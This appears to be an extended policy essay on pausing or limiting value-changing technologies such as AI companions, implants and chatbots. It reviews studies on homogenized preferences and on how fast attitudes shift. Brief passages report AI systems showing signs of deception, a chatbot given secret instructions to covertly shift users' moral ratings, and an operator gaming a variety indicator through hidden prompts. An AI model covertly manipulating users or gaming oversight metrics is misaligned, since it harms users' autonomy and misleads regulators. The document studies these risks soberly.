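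He has since had wider doubts. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post from February 2026, he says it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". His example is Anthropic, the AI company he joined in 2025, which adopted stricter safeguards that May because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from weapons advice was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, there was no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky has an interest here, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, and the post defends the company's decision to loosen its commitments. But the problem he describes is real, and it is probably worse for technologies that change values, where evidence arrives more slowly and people also disagree about what counts as harm.

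Someone has to decide in advance whether a tripwire pauses a product when the evidence neither strongly indicates harm nor shows that the risk is low. If the rule requires strong evidence of harm, the product will stay in use for years while nobody knows whether it is harmful. Pausing it whenever its maker can't show that the risk is low would come close to a moratorium.

### Why its supporters prefer it to a moratorium

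The main attraction of tripwires is that people who disagree about the danger can agree on the rule. People who expect companion apps to change their users' values quickly can accept it because they expect a pause soon, and sceptics can accept it because they expect to pay for little more than some surveys. Sceptics have no such reason to accept a moratorium, which would pause the apps without waiting for a measured change in values.

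Allowing use under a limit also keeps producing evidence about the technology's effects, provided that the operator measures them and an independent party can check the results. A moratorium that can end only once researchers understand those effects would prevent the use they need to study.

Limits can also reward better design, because an app that keeps its users close to the baseline can keep operating, whereas a moratorium would stop it too. Carroll and colleagues' simulation gives some idea of how much engagement such an app might lose. They trained one system purely for long-term engagement and another that also had to choose items suited to the preferences users would have had under each of the two baselines. Engagement was about 30 percent lower with the second system (5.28, down from 7.49), but the score for suiting users' initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, and the score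 for the random-feed baseline rose from −1.09 to 4.57. The results show that a system can influence people less and still hold their attention. They are a poor guide to a real company's losses, though, because the users were simulated and the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which the first system would profit from manipulating them.

Supporters of a moratorium could answer that they too can set rules later, once more is known. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a risk of waiting. It imagines a 2020 commitment to pause AI development if systems showed signs of deception, and argues that systems have since met or nearly met that condition without any pause. The lack of a pause may partly reflect learning, since people in 2020 knew little about the systems they would have been regulating. But without a written limit, it is hard to tell whether people have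 learned something or just got used to the signs of deception.

All these arguments are stronger for software than for implants. An operator can withdraw a companion app update in a day, and in the example above the user's score then recovered within two months. Pausing sales of an implant doesn't help people who already have one. Someone could therefore consistently support a moratorium on consumer implants and limits triggered by measurement for chatbots.

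## The case against pausing a technology because it changes values

Opponents of both moratoria and tripwires deny that a change in people's values, however large, is in itself a reason to pause a technology. They argue that values have always changed, often because of new technology and often for the better, so a change is no sign that something has gone wrong. On this view, regulators should step in when a product injures, deceives or manipulates people, but should not otherwise try to protect existing values. No single text defends the whole position. Its parts come from writers on human enhancement, moral history and AI design, none of whom were writing about tripwires.

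### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers. Among those with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred to keep their service at its existing price, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58.3 percent preferred to keep their service, and only 5.8 percent chose the reliable one.

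Their main example is a safe way to raise intelligence, but the test works in the same way for a drug that makes people more generous. Suppose people give 2 percent of their income to strangers in need, and the drug would permanently double that. A critic says the result would be bad, because donors would neglect their families and swindlers would prosper. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the critic whether the opposite change would be good, for instance a drug that cut giving to 1 percent.
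2. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is committed to saying that 2 percent is a local optimum, a level from which a small move in either direction makes things worse.
3. Ask her why. Very few of the possible levels are local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were.
4. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

This raises a difficulty for Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence, which counts movement in any direction away from the baseline against a system. Anyone who defends the limit by claiming that all such movement is bad assumes that the baseline is a local optimum.

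Bostrom and Ord consider four answers the critic could give. The first is that evolution has already found the best level, but evolution selects for reproduction rather than well-being, and it did so in a very different environment. The second is that the change might be expensive, but society would pay for it only once and keep the benefits. The third is that the drug might have terrible unforeseen effects. They reply that it might also have wonderful ones, and that uncertainty is a reason to keep the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. The fourth is that a radically altered person might no longer be the same person, so the old self would gain nothing. They find this more plausible for very large changes, but point out that children change profoundly as they grow up and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

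A second version, the Double Reversal Test, deals with all four answers at once. Suppose a pollutant halves people's generosity, and everyone takes the drug to get back to 2 percent. Years later the pollutant is about to disappear, and giving will rise to 4 percent unless someone intervenes. Anyone who thinks the government shouldn't put the pollutant back has accepted a world of 4 percent, with its risks and the disruption of adjusting to it. Bostrom and Ord would conclude that there is a strong prima facie case for taking the drug even if there had never been a pollutant.

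### Replies to the test

Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook a way to meet the burden of proof in their reversal test, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think. Values are a difficult case for the test. A person can judge whether more intelligence would be good by using values that the enhancement leaves unchanged, but a generosity drug changes the values themselves. Suppose a woman believes that family should come well before strangers. She will expect people who care either more or less about strangers than she does to make worse choices. Her values are therefore a local optimum by her own standards, which is neither a coincidence nor a bias. But she has no similar reason to think that her society's average level of generosity is right, and many people wish that others were more generous.

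The philosopher G. A. Cohen suggested another answer, that people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. A community could use this argument to defend its traditions of hospitality or worship, but not its prejudices, because the argument protects only those present values that are worth something.

Treating generosity as a single quantity is also a problem, because on Schwartz's questionnaire one priority can rise only if others fall. One drug might make people more generous by making them less ambitious, and another by making them less careful. A critic could reasonably welcome one and reject the other.

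A supporter of tripwires can reply more simply that she wants to limit how fast values change and has no view on where they should end up. A critic can then apply the test to speed and ask whether, if faster change would be bad, slower change would be bad too. She can answer that slower change would be an improvement, because phones and apps already change people too fast. Bostrom and Ord accept that a view of this kind may pass the test. Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to think parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they have now, so he isn't defending the status quo. Someone who thinks values now change at exactly the right speed would have more to explain.

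### The contraceptive pill

The reversal test concerns hypothetical drugs, but real technologies have changed what people thought was right. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and others call this techno-moral change. Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina, in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022), explain it by treating values as tools for evaluating situations. When a technology creates situations that people can't evaluate well with their old values, they revise those values.

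The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, fits this account well. Sex outside marriage used to carry a serious risk of pregnancy, and the norms against it partly served to protect women and children from poverty and disgrace. Once women could reliably prevent pregnancy, the norms lost some of their purpose. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra distinguish effects on people's decisions, relationships and perceptions. The pill plausibly had all three, because it gave women a new option, shifted power between women and men, and made it easier to see sex and reproduction as separate matters.

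In Gallup's polls, about two thirds of Americans called sex before marriage wrong in 1969, and only about half did in 1973. A rule that paused a product after a 10-point shift in five years would have paused the pill. An indicator of dependence might also have been triggered if it counted distress at losing the product, since many women had planned their education and careers around the pill. But their distress would have been a sensible response to the prospect of an unwanted pregnancy. An indicator of preference homogenization probably would not have been triggered, because women's plans for their lives became more varied.

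Early pills also contained much more hormone than later ones and could cause blood clots. This health risk was a good reason for regulators to act, and they could do so without measuring anyone's morals.

A defender of tripwires would rightly object that the polls do not isolate the pill's effect. Feminism, the student movement and wider access to education were changing attitudes at the same time, so the pill's own contribution might have stayed below 10 points. But researchers in 1973 could not have measured that contribution by comparing users with an unaffected group, because women who never took the pill lived in the same changing society. Regulators would have had to pause the pill based on the overall figure or admit that they could not apply their rule.

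Opponents of pausing chose the pill as an example knowing how things turned out, so it favours their case. People who approve of the change today also hold values that the pill helped to form. One false alarm doesn't discredit a rule that might stop several harmful products, but it does show how much harm a false alarm can do, since more women would have had unwanted pregnancies if the pill had been paused.

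### Freezing present values

If officials had paused the contraceptive pill until attitudes returned to their earlier level, they would have been protecting the sexual morality of the 1960s. Opponents of tripwires fear that any limit measured from present values will protect those values in the same way. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled what happens when a personal AI assistant keeps pulling its user towards the values she used to hold. They were not studying pauses, but their model offers a way to make the fear precise.

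In the simplest version, V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that would serve her best in current conditions. Conditions change, so E moves at a constant velocity v. The other two change as follows:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here w is how quickly the user learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant pulls her, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its model. In the long run, her values trail behind E by a distance of

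(α + λ) / (λw) × the speed of E

With the researchers' default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), she is 40 time steps behind. She would be 20 steps behind without the assistant's pull, and 24 steps behind with an assistant that updated five times as fast.

A tripwire that held people to an old baseline could act like the assistant. Measuring every change from users' initial values corresponds to setting λ to zero, so that M never updates and the user falls further behind for as long as conditions keep changing. A baseline taken from a comparison group without the technology would change as conditions did, so the objection would be much weaker.

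The analogy is loose, however, because a pause removes one influence on people's values but doesn't pull those values back. Family, work and the news continue to influence them. In the model, the technology itself causes the lock-in, so pausing the assistants would help users adapt. A tripwire based on initial values would never trigger that pause, because the users would appear to have changed very little.

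The objection is stronger when it concerns institutions. Tomašev and colleagues extend the model so that E is partly drawn towards whatever the population already values. If this pull is as strong as people's own learning, E moves at half the speed that outside conditions alone would produce. Adding the default assistant reduces the speed to a third. Something similar could happen if legislators set thresholds according to public opinion, and the thresholds then kept public opinion from changing. A fixed end date for every pause would reduce this danger, while requiring values to return to the baseline before a pause could end would increase it.

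All of this assumes that movement towards E is an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues concede that some shifts are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that attachment to older values may protect people in those cases. Whether lock-in is bad therefore depends on whether the changes it prevents would have been good. Supporters of tripwires hoped to avoid that question by limiting only the size and speed of change, but whoever decides how long a pause should last has to answer it.

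### The European dispute over brain stimulation

Bublitz and colleagues expect little loss from their moratorium. But a European Union dispute over much milder devices suggests that a rule for non-medical products can also affect medicine.

The devices stimulate the brain from outside the skull with magnetic fields or weak electric currents. Doctors use them to treat depression, researchers use them on healthy volunteers, and companies sell some of them to people who want to think better. In July 2022, six member states asked the European Commission to move devices without a medical purpose into Class III, the highest risk class, which also contains deep brain stimulators. The Commission took public comments for four weeks in August and September and adopted the change on December 1. Equipment for medical use stayed in Class IIa or IIb, so the same machine could face stricter rules when used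 on a healthy person than when used to treat a patient.

In *European reclassification of non-invasive brain stimulation as class III medical devices*, Baeken, Arns, Brunelin and colleagues (2023) protested the change on behalf of the European Society for Brain Stimulation. They predicted higher costs, long research delays and less access to treatment, and feared that doctors would turn to alternatives with worse side effects. An opinion paper, *The consequences of the new European reclassification of non-invasive brain stimulation devices*, calls the reclassification and the wider device rules an "existential threat to research and treatment".

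Two years after the change, Antal and colleagues (2025) reported in *Note of concern regarding the sources of scientific evidence* that ethics committees had been misinformed about the rule and that research projects had faced significant delays, although the EU had said that research would be unaffected. They also found that only five of the ten sources supplied by the member states dealt with brain stimulation, and that one of those five recommended the same rules for medical and non-medical use. The official list of risks included "atypical brain development", a phrase they trace to a 2012 essay speculating about what future treatments might do to children.

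PlatoScience, a Danish manufacturer, complained to the European Ombudsman. According to the Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission*, the Commission had never verified that the evidence was up to date, and most of it came from 2013 and 2014. The inquiry did not examine whether Class III was the right class. In its reply, the Commission promised to ask its scientific committee for an opinion on the risks and then decide whether to act.

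The people who protested have an interest in lighter rules. The EU was worried about seizures and headaches, not values, and it did not order a pause, since companies could still sell a device that passed the stricter assessment. The spill-over into medicine and research matters more for tripwires. PlatoScience complained to the European Ombudsman that ethics boards and the bodies that certify devices had begun to cite the listed risks when they dealt with medical and research uses. It said it was not trying to change the class for non-medical use. An announcement that a consumer implant had crossed a threshold for changing people's values could easily affect patients in the same way.

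On the other hand, the member states could rely on old papers because nobody had specified in advance what evidence would justify a higher class. A well-designed tripwire would have specified that evidence.

### Judging the manner of influence

Opponents of pauses can still reject some influences on values, by judging how a technology influences people rather than how far their values move. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, comes close to this approach. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

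A rule of this kind would have allowed the pill, which changed morals by giving women an option, without deceiving anyone. Like a limit on size and speed, it would not depend on whether a companion app made its users kinder or crueller. It would restrict the app only if the app manipulated them. Regulators could look for manipulation in the app's design and conversations without waiting years for a survey. If they found the app lying to lonely users to keep them talking, they could act at once.

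The Act still requires some measurement. A regulator needs a baseline to show that someone would have decided differently, and a threshold for "significant harm". But these judgements concern particular decisions, which are easier to examine than a population's values.

The weakness of the approach is that values can shift without manipulation, as people's priorities briefly did after the neutral chatbot conversations in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. If years of such conversations had a lasting effect, a rule based on how values change would probably never detect it. An opponent of pauses could say that this is no different from the influence of novels or city life, which nobody proposes to halt. But unlike a novelist, a chatbot can talk to hundreds of millions of people every week and adapt to each of them.

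Brain implants change motivation through electric current rather than through reasons, so a strict rule about how technologies may change values might forbid even a change that the user had asked for. If her informed consent makes the change acceptable, the question is again whether anyone can give informed consent to effects that nobody has studied.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions, and the evidence bears on some of them much more than on others.

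| Question | Moratorium | Tripwire | No pause for changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurement:** can anyone detect a harmful change in values? | Not yet, so researchers must develop the tests first | Well enough to justify a temporary pause | A survey can detect change, but not whether it is harmful |
| **Timing:** when should regulators step in? | Before sale | When an indicator crosses its threshold | When there is manipulation or ordinary harm |
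| **Judgment:** who decides whether a change is acceptable? | Experts and the public, before consumers use the product | People who fix the rule before the product affects them | Users, unless someone has manipulated them |
| **Authority:** who can halt the product? | The regulator that controls access to the market | A trigger holder named in advance | Courts and existing regulators, on existing grounds |
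| **Compliance:** what must companies do even when it costs them money? | Stay out of the market | Report the indicator honestly and pause when told to | Disclose how their products influence people |

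## Can a loss of variety in preferences be measured?

One candidate measure for a tripwire is the variety of what people in a population want or value. Preference homogenization is a fall in that variety. If millions of people take advice from the same few chatbots, they may come to want the same things. This could happen without making any individual user worse off, so a survey of harm to individuals could miss it. Most of the research that seems relevant studies something other than preferences. Some researchers compare the answers that AI models give, and others compare texts that people wrote with AI help. But people can ignore advice that every model gives, and they can still want different things even if chatbot editing makes their letters sound the same.

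### Counting options and measuring distances

Suppose a survey asks users of the companion app how they would most like to spend a free evening. It offers five answers: seeing friends, seeing family, exercising, reading, or talking to the companion. If each answer gets 20 percent, the effective number of options is 5. If 80 percent choose the companion and 5 percent choose each of the others, all five answers still have supporters, but the effective number is only about 2.2.

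To get this figure, researchers first calculate the Shannon entropy, H, from the share p of people who choose each answer:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

The effective number is e^H, where H is the entropy. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compares the emotional responses of AI models and people, defines it as the number of equally likely categories that would have the same entropy. In the uneven case, H = −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 4 × 0.05 × ln 0.05), which is about 0.78, so the effective number is about 2.2.

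Two equally popular answers would give an effective number of 2, close to 2.2, so it helps to report the share of the most popular answer as well. The effective number also doesn't depend on which answer is most popular. If 80 percent of users once preferred seeing friends and 80 percent now prefer the companion, the effective number stays at 2.2.

Another limitation is that the effective number treats all answers as equally different, although seeing friends is more like seeing family than like reading. Rao's quadratic entropy takes this into account. It is the average difference between two people picked at random:

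Q = sum over all pairs of answers i and j of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between answers i and j, which is 0 if they are identical. If any two different answers are 1 apart, Q is 0.80 in the even case and 0.35 in the uneven one. If "friends" and "family" are only 0.5 apart, Q in the even case falls to 0.76.

Texts don't come in ready-made categories, so researchers usually compare them by mean pairwise similarity. Software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones, and researchers average it over all pairs. If distance is defined as one minus similarity, Rao's measure is one minus this average. This method saves the work of sorting texts by hand, but it is only useful if the similarity scores roughly match people's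 judgments.

### Models that answer alike

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among a model's own answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. The researchers fear that repeated exposure to such similar answers will make people think more alike in the long run.

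For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random and found similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they would score much higher even if two very different people had written them. The researchers themselves describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

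Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a fairer comparison by picking out pairs of answers in the original data that responded to the same request with different ideas. For example, one metaphor compared time to a river and another compared it to a thief. They identified these pairs with clustering software and, separately, with a language model that labelled each answer's main idea. The median similarity of the pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8, the level the original paper had treated as a sign of convergence.

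Models still repeat themselves under this test, though much less than the random pairs suggested. About 61 percent of the original paper's same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Nobody knows how much of the remaining similarity is specific to models, because both sets of answers came from models.

The measured variety of metaphors about time depends heavily on how answers are counted. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 models, and 80.5 percent of them compared time to a river. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but 132 answers listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86. If a tripwire had been set to pause the models when the number fell below 3, it would have fired only if the analyst excluded the answers that listed several metaphors.

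People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human answers might be just as concentrated. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online for metaphors, but discarded the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It compared AI essays with 1,039 human ones from 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, and others discussed religious purification or how hygiene varies between cultures.

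The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The newspaper invited its writers, and editors rarely invite several people to say the same thing. Kim and colleagues also compared individual human essays with one representative argument per model, which leaves out each model's less typical answers. When they asked the models for varied essays, the share of unique arguments rose to between 45 and 82 percent, depending on the model. Even so, a typical model produced only about half of the human writers' distinct arguments. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found a similar tendency in standardized creativity tests, where models' answers resembled one another more than people's did, even after controlling for the structure of the answers.

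The choice of measure can determine whether models seem to be converging or diverging. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. Whole-text embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.417 with their judgments of meaning, compared with 0.606 for matching the answers sentence by sentence. Among models released between 2024 and 2026, the distance between different models shrank by 10.0 percent on the whole-text measure but grew by 9.6 percent on the sentence measure. On most measures that changed significantly, each model became more repetitive while different models grew further apart.

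Even if the similarity of answers could be measured reliably, it might be a poor reason to pause a particular product. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found strong convergence as soon as a model had learned to follow instructions, before any training on people's preferences. A model they trained on an example comparing time to a sandwich still compared time to a river in 48 percent of its answers. They conclude that this tendency probably comes from the first and largest stage of training, on huge amounts of text. If so, pausing the latest update would do little, because the previous version would have the same tendency.

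### People who write alike

Similar answers affect human variety only if people adopt them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 could use a chatbot in any way they liked, and the other 45, the control group, had no AI. In the chatbot group, 28 people wrote most of the essay themselves, including 12 who refused to let the chatbot write any of it, and their essays resembled those of the control group. The other 27 relied heavily on the chatbot, and their essays formed a tight cluster that no control group essay fell into. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9 percent higher among these heavy users than in the control group.

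That last figure does not come from a randomized comparison, because the heavy users chose how much to use the chatbot. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let a chatbot write for them. Comparing all 55 with the 45 would avoid this problem, though it would dilute any effect. The essays also cannot show that anyone's opinion had changed. Heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, so the neutral position may have been the chatbot's rather than theirs. They were still about as satisfied with the result as everyone else.

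The same researchers avoided self-selection in a second study. They asked three models to revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small changes in different directions, while the models made larger changes in a common direction. Some models changed an essay's conclusion even when asked only to correct the grammar. The students' revisions are a good human baseline, but the study measures what models do to texts, and no student had the chance to reject the models' changes.

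Researchers can check more easily in computer code than in essays whether people keep their own ideas while adopting a machine's wording. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where contestants compete to solve the same data problem. He used one measure for the code's literal wording and another for its approach. To check them, he wrote test programs that combined five methods with five naming styles. As intended, the wording measure grouped these programs by naming style and the approach measure grouped them by method.

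Burtch first examines an arbitrary choice, the starting number that many programs need for their random calculations. Programmers have long liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Before ChatGPT's release, the share of such programs that used 42 was rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month. Afterwards it rose by about 1.2 points a month, according to his regression, and reached 91.9 percent in May 2026. (The 0.92 points given in his text is the increase in the monthly rate.) The wording of programs also became more alike, mainly in mundane parts such as variable names and the commands that load data. He found no significant convergence in approach.

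Burtch found the same pattern when he looked only at people who had competed before ChatGPT, so a change in who enters the contests cannot explain these results. His evidence that approaches stayed varied is weaker. The average distance between approaches changed by an estimated −0.0007 per month, but the margin of error extends to −0.0021. The change for wording was −0.0017, so approaches may have converged as fast as wording. A second measure, which counts the independent ways in which programs differ, is better evidence for his claim because it fell clearly for wording and not for approach. However, contests with more AI-written code had slightly more similar approaches.

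Burtch's explanation is that people lose variety only in the choices they leave to the machine. A Kaggle contestant tells the assistant which method to use but lets it name the variables. Kaggle also rewards people for beating one another, which gives them a reason to try something different. Someone who asks a chatbot how to spend her weekend has no such incentive, and she is delegating the choice that matters.

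### A model of convergence

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe mathematically how a shared AI model could make writers converge. They represent a writer's style, p, as the shares of her writing in which she uses each of several alternatives. Each writer also has a preferred style, r, and the AI has a style, q. In the simplest version that includes preferences, a writer's style at the next step is

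p(t+1) = (1 − α) × p(t) + α × [(1 − λ) × r + λ × q]

Here α is how quickly she adapts, and λ is how strongly she is drawn to the AI's style instead of her own preference. Her style eventually settles at (1 − λ)r + λq, and α affects only how soon it gets there.

For example, suppose Anna likes to begin 90 percent of her letters with "Dear", Ben likes to begin 10 percent of his that way, and the AI does so half the time. If λ is 0.5, Anna ends up at 70 percent and Ben at 30 percent. If λ is 1, both end up at 50 percent. Retraining the AI on its users' letters would change the style they converge on, but if everyone had the same λ, it would not change how far apart they ended up. An AI personalized to each writer could preserve more of the difference.

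Thejaswi and colleagues measure variety by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between writers, which is 0 when their styles are identical. When λ is 0.5, the gap between Anna and Ben halves, but the divergence falls by 78 percent, from 0.37 to 0.08. A tripwire set to fire when the divergence falls by half would fire after the gap had shrunk by about a quarter.

The paper also gives a reason why users may not protect variety themselves. A writer who adopts the common style gains clarity and perhaps a better reception, but other people share in the loss of her distinctive voice. Each writer can therefore conform more than is best for the group.

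As Thejaswi and colleagues say, the model covers style, not ideas. Using it for value priorities would raise a further problem, because it keeps Anna and Ben different by assuming that each person's preferred style, r, never changes. A value-affecting technology could change r itself. If constant use slowly drew each person's preferences towards the AI's, variety could disappear even at a low λ.

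### People who want alike

Research on choices comes closer to measuring preferences. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent act for 1,000 users, choosing one page from each of a set of pairs of Facebook pages that the user already followed. Compared with random picks, the agent favoured more popular pages. This effect was small, and smaller when the agent had information about the user. But an agent with this information narrowed the range of topics within each user's choices more than an agent without it did. An indicator that measured only differences between people would miss this narrowing.

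In a second study, 348 participants built lists of films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150 items, and AI agents then made the same kind of list for them. The generic agent's choices were far more conventional than the participants' own. The personalized agent's choices were more distinctive than the participants' own, which is the opposite of the result with Facebook pages.

A less prominent result matters more for preference homogenization. Participants' own choices were about equally distinctive and varied whether they saw the catalogue in random order or sorted by ChatGPT. People who let an agent choose may therefore end up with more similar films without their tastes becoming more similar. But the study covered only one session, and years of watching what an agent picks might change someone's taste. Kanwal and Tran cite earlier research in which recommender systems made people's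 consumption more alike over time, but consumption depends on what a system shows people as well as on what they like.

Repeated surveys measure values directly. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) used answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. Values diverged worldwide over that period, most sharply those concerning tolerance and self-expression, although neighbouring countries became more alike. The questions with the greatest divergence included whether homosexuality and euthanasia are justifiable and whether children should learn obedience, according to *World Value Drift*, an Overcoming Bias blog post on the study. The worldwide divergence is evidence against the idea that modern technology makes everyone want the same things, because satellite television, the internet and smartphones spread during those four decades.

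This is strong evidence against the simple claim that values are becoming the same everywhere, but it concerns only differences between countries. Suppose answers to a question range from 2 to 6 in one country and from 4 to 8 in another, with averages of 4 and 6. Years later, everyone in the first country answers 3 and everyone in the second answers 7. The countries have moved further apart, but there is no longer any variety within either one. The data also end in the year ChatGPT was released and don't compare users of any technology with non-users. They are more useful for judging the size of a change, since a shift can be compared with the gap between two countries.

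No published study appears to have followed people for months or years to see whether an AI product makes their values more alike. The closest direct test is the half-hour experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which chatbot users' priorities shifted in the same direction but did not become more alike.

Questionnaires can also miss variety. Sepúlveda Coelho (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed people's own descriptions of what they want from AI systems and found that they define even apparently shared values, such as truthfulness, in conflicting ways. If everyone ticks "truthfulness", the effective number of answers is 1, but one person may want a chatbot that reports the expert consensus and another may want one that questions it.

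### What a usable indicator would need

Above all, an indicator needs a human comparison group. Suppose that the companion app has a waiting list of 4,000 people and the operator admits half of them at random. Both groups fill in Schwartz's values questionnaire at the start and again after a year. Researchers calculate the average distance between the value priorities of two people in the same group. At the start it is 2.0 in both groups. A year later it is 1.6 among users and 1.9 among those still waiting. Variety among users has fallen by 20 percent, but some of that would have happened without the app, whose own effect is closer to 16 percent. These figures are invented, but researchers already know how to do the calculation.

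To keep the comparison group human, researchers would need to supervise at least some of the answers, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that people who answer online may hand the task to a chatbot. They could not save money by asking an AI to imitate people who don't use the app. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), simulated answers about abortion and immigration were much more uniform within demographic groups than those of real American survey respondents. Compared with such a baseline, real users would look varied even if the app had made their preferences more alike.

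Researchers would have to follow the same people, as Burtch did when he looked only at experienced contestants, because newcomers could hide a loss of variety. They should also report variety within countries and age groups, and they should report the average answer because a whole population can shift its values without losing variety.

The operator should fix the measure, baseline and threshold in advance because, as Qiu and colleagues found, one measure of variety can rise while another falls. An indicator based on the chatbot's own answers would be especially easy to manipulate. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding-based measure of variety nearly tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance. An operator could add a hidden instruction like this without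 changing what its users had come to want.

Random error in people's answers makes their preferences look more varied than they are, and can hide a real loss of variety. If half of the measured variance is error, a 20 percent fall in the true variance will appear as a fall of only 10 percent. Asking everyone twice, a few weeks apart, would let researchers estimate the error and correct for it. This would double the cost of the survey, but without the correction, a tripwire set at a 15 percent fall would not be triggered by the true fall of 20 percent in this example.

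## Can the speed of attitude change serve as a warning?

An indicator of variety in people's views misses any change that moves everyone in the same direction. Measuring how fast views move could catch such a change. It could also give an early warning, because a questionnaire can pick up an attitude shift within minutes, whereas a change in lasting values takes years to show.

The indicator is the change among users beyond the baseline, divided by the time it took:

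speed = (change among users − change in the comparison group) / time

Rahman and colleagues calculated the top line of this fraction in their experiment with "thinking partner" chatbots. After the conversation, the personal-focus score of ChatGPT's users had risen by 0.429 points more than that of people who only read a text. Whether that is a lot depends on how much people differ anyway, so researchers divide the change by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, to get Cohen's d. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.837 before the conversations, so d was 0.429 / 0.837, or about 0.51. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 70 percent of it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

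Cohen's d doesn't include time, so a shift of 0.51 could have taken ten minutes or ten years. It also depends on which standard deviation the researcher divides by, and that choice matters a lot in one of the two experiments most relevant to the indicator.

### Two experiments with different answers

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the effect size (d) was 0.46 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini, somewhat smaller than for ChatGPT. The shift had faded by the next task. Chatbot users also spent about four minutes longer on the middle part of the session, so some of the temporary shift may have come from more time to think.

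Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, reported a more worrying result. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong (average age 23) to rate eight short scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again.

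For four of the scenes, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Arguing for strictness raised the average rating from 3.19 to 4.44, and arguing for leniency lowered it from 7.49 to 7.10. Two weeks later, the averages were 4.67 and 6.97. Ratings barely moved after the harmless chats.

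| | Rahman and colleagues | Teng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot's instructions** | Help people think, and recommend nothing | Lower high ratings and raise low ones, without saying so |
| **Comparison** | Reading an AI-written text about the same dilemma | Chatting about an unrelated topic |
| **Outcome** | Value priorities | Judgments of particular scenes |
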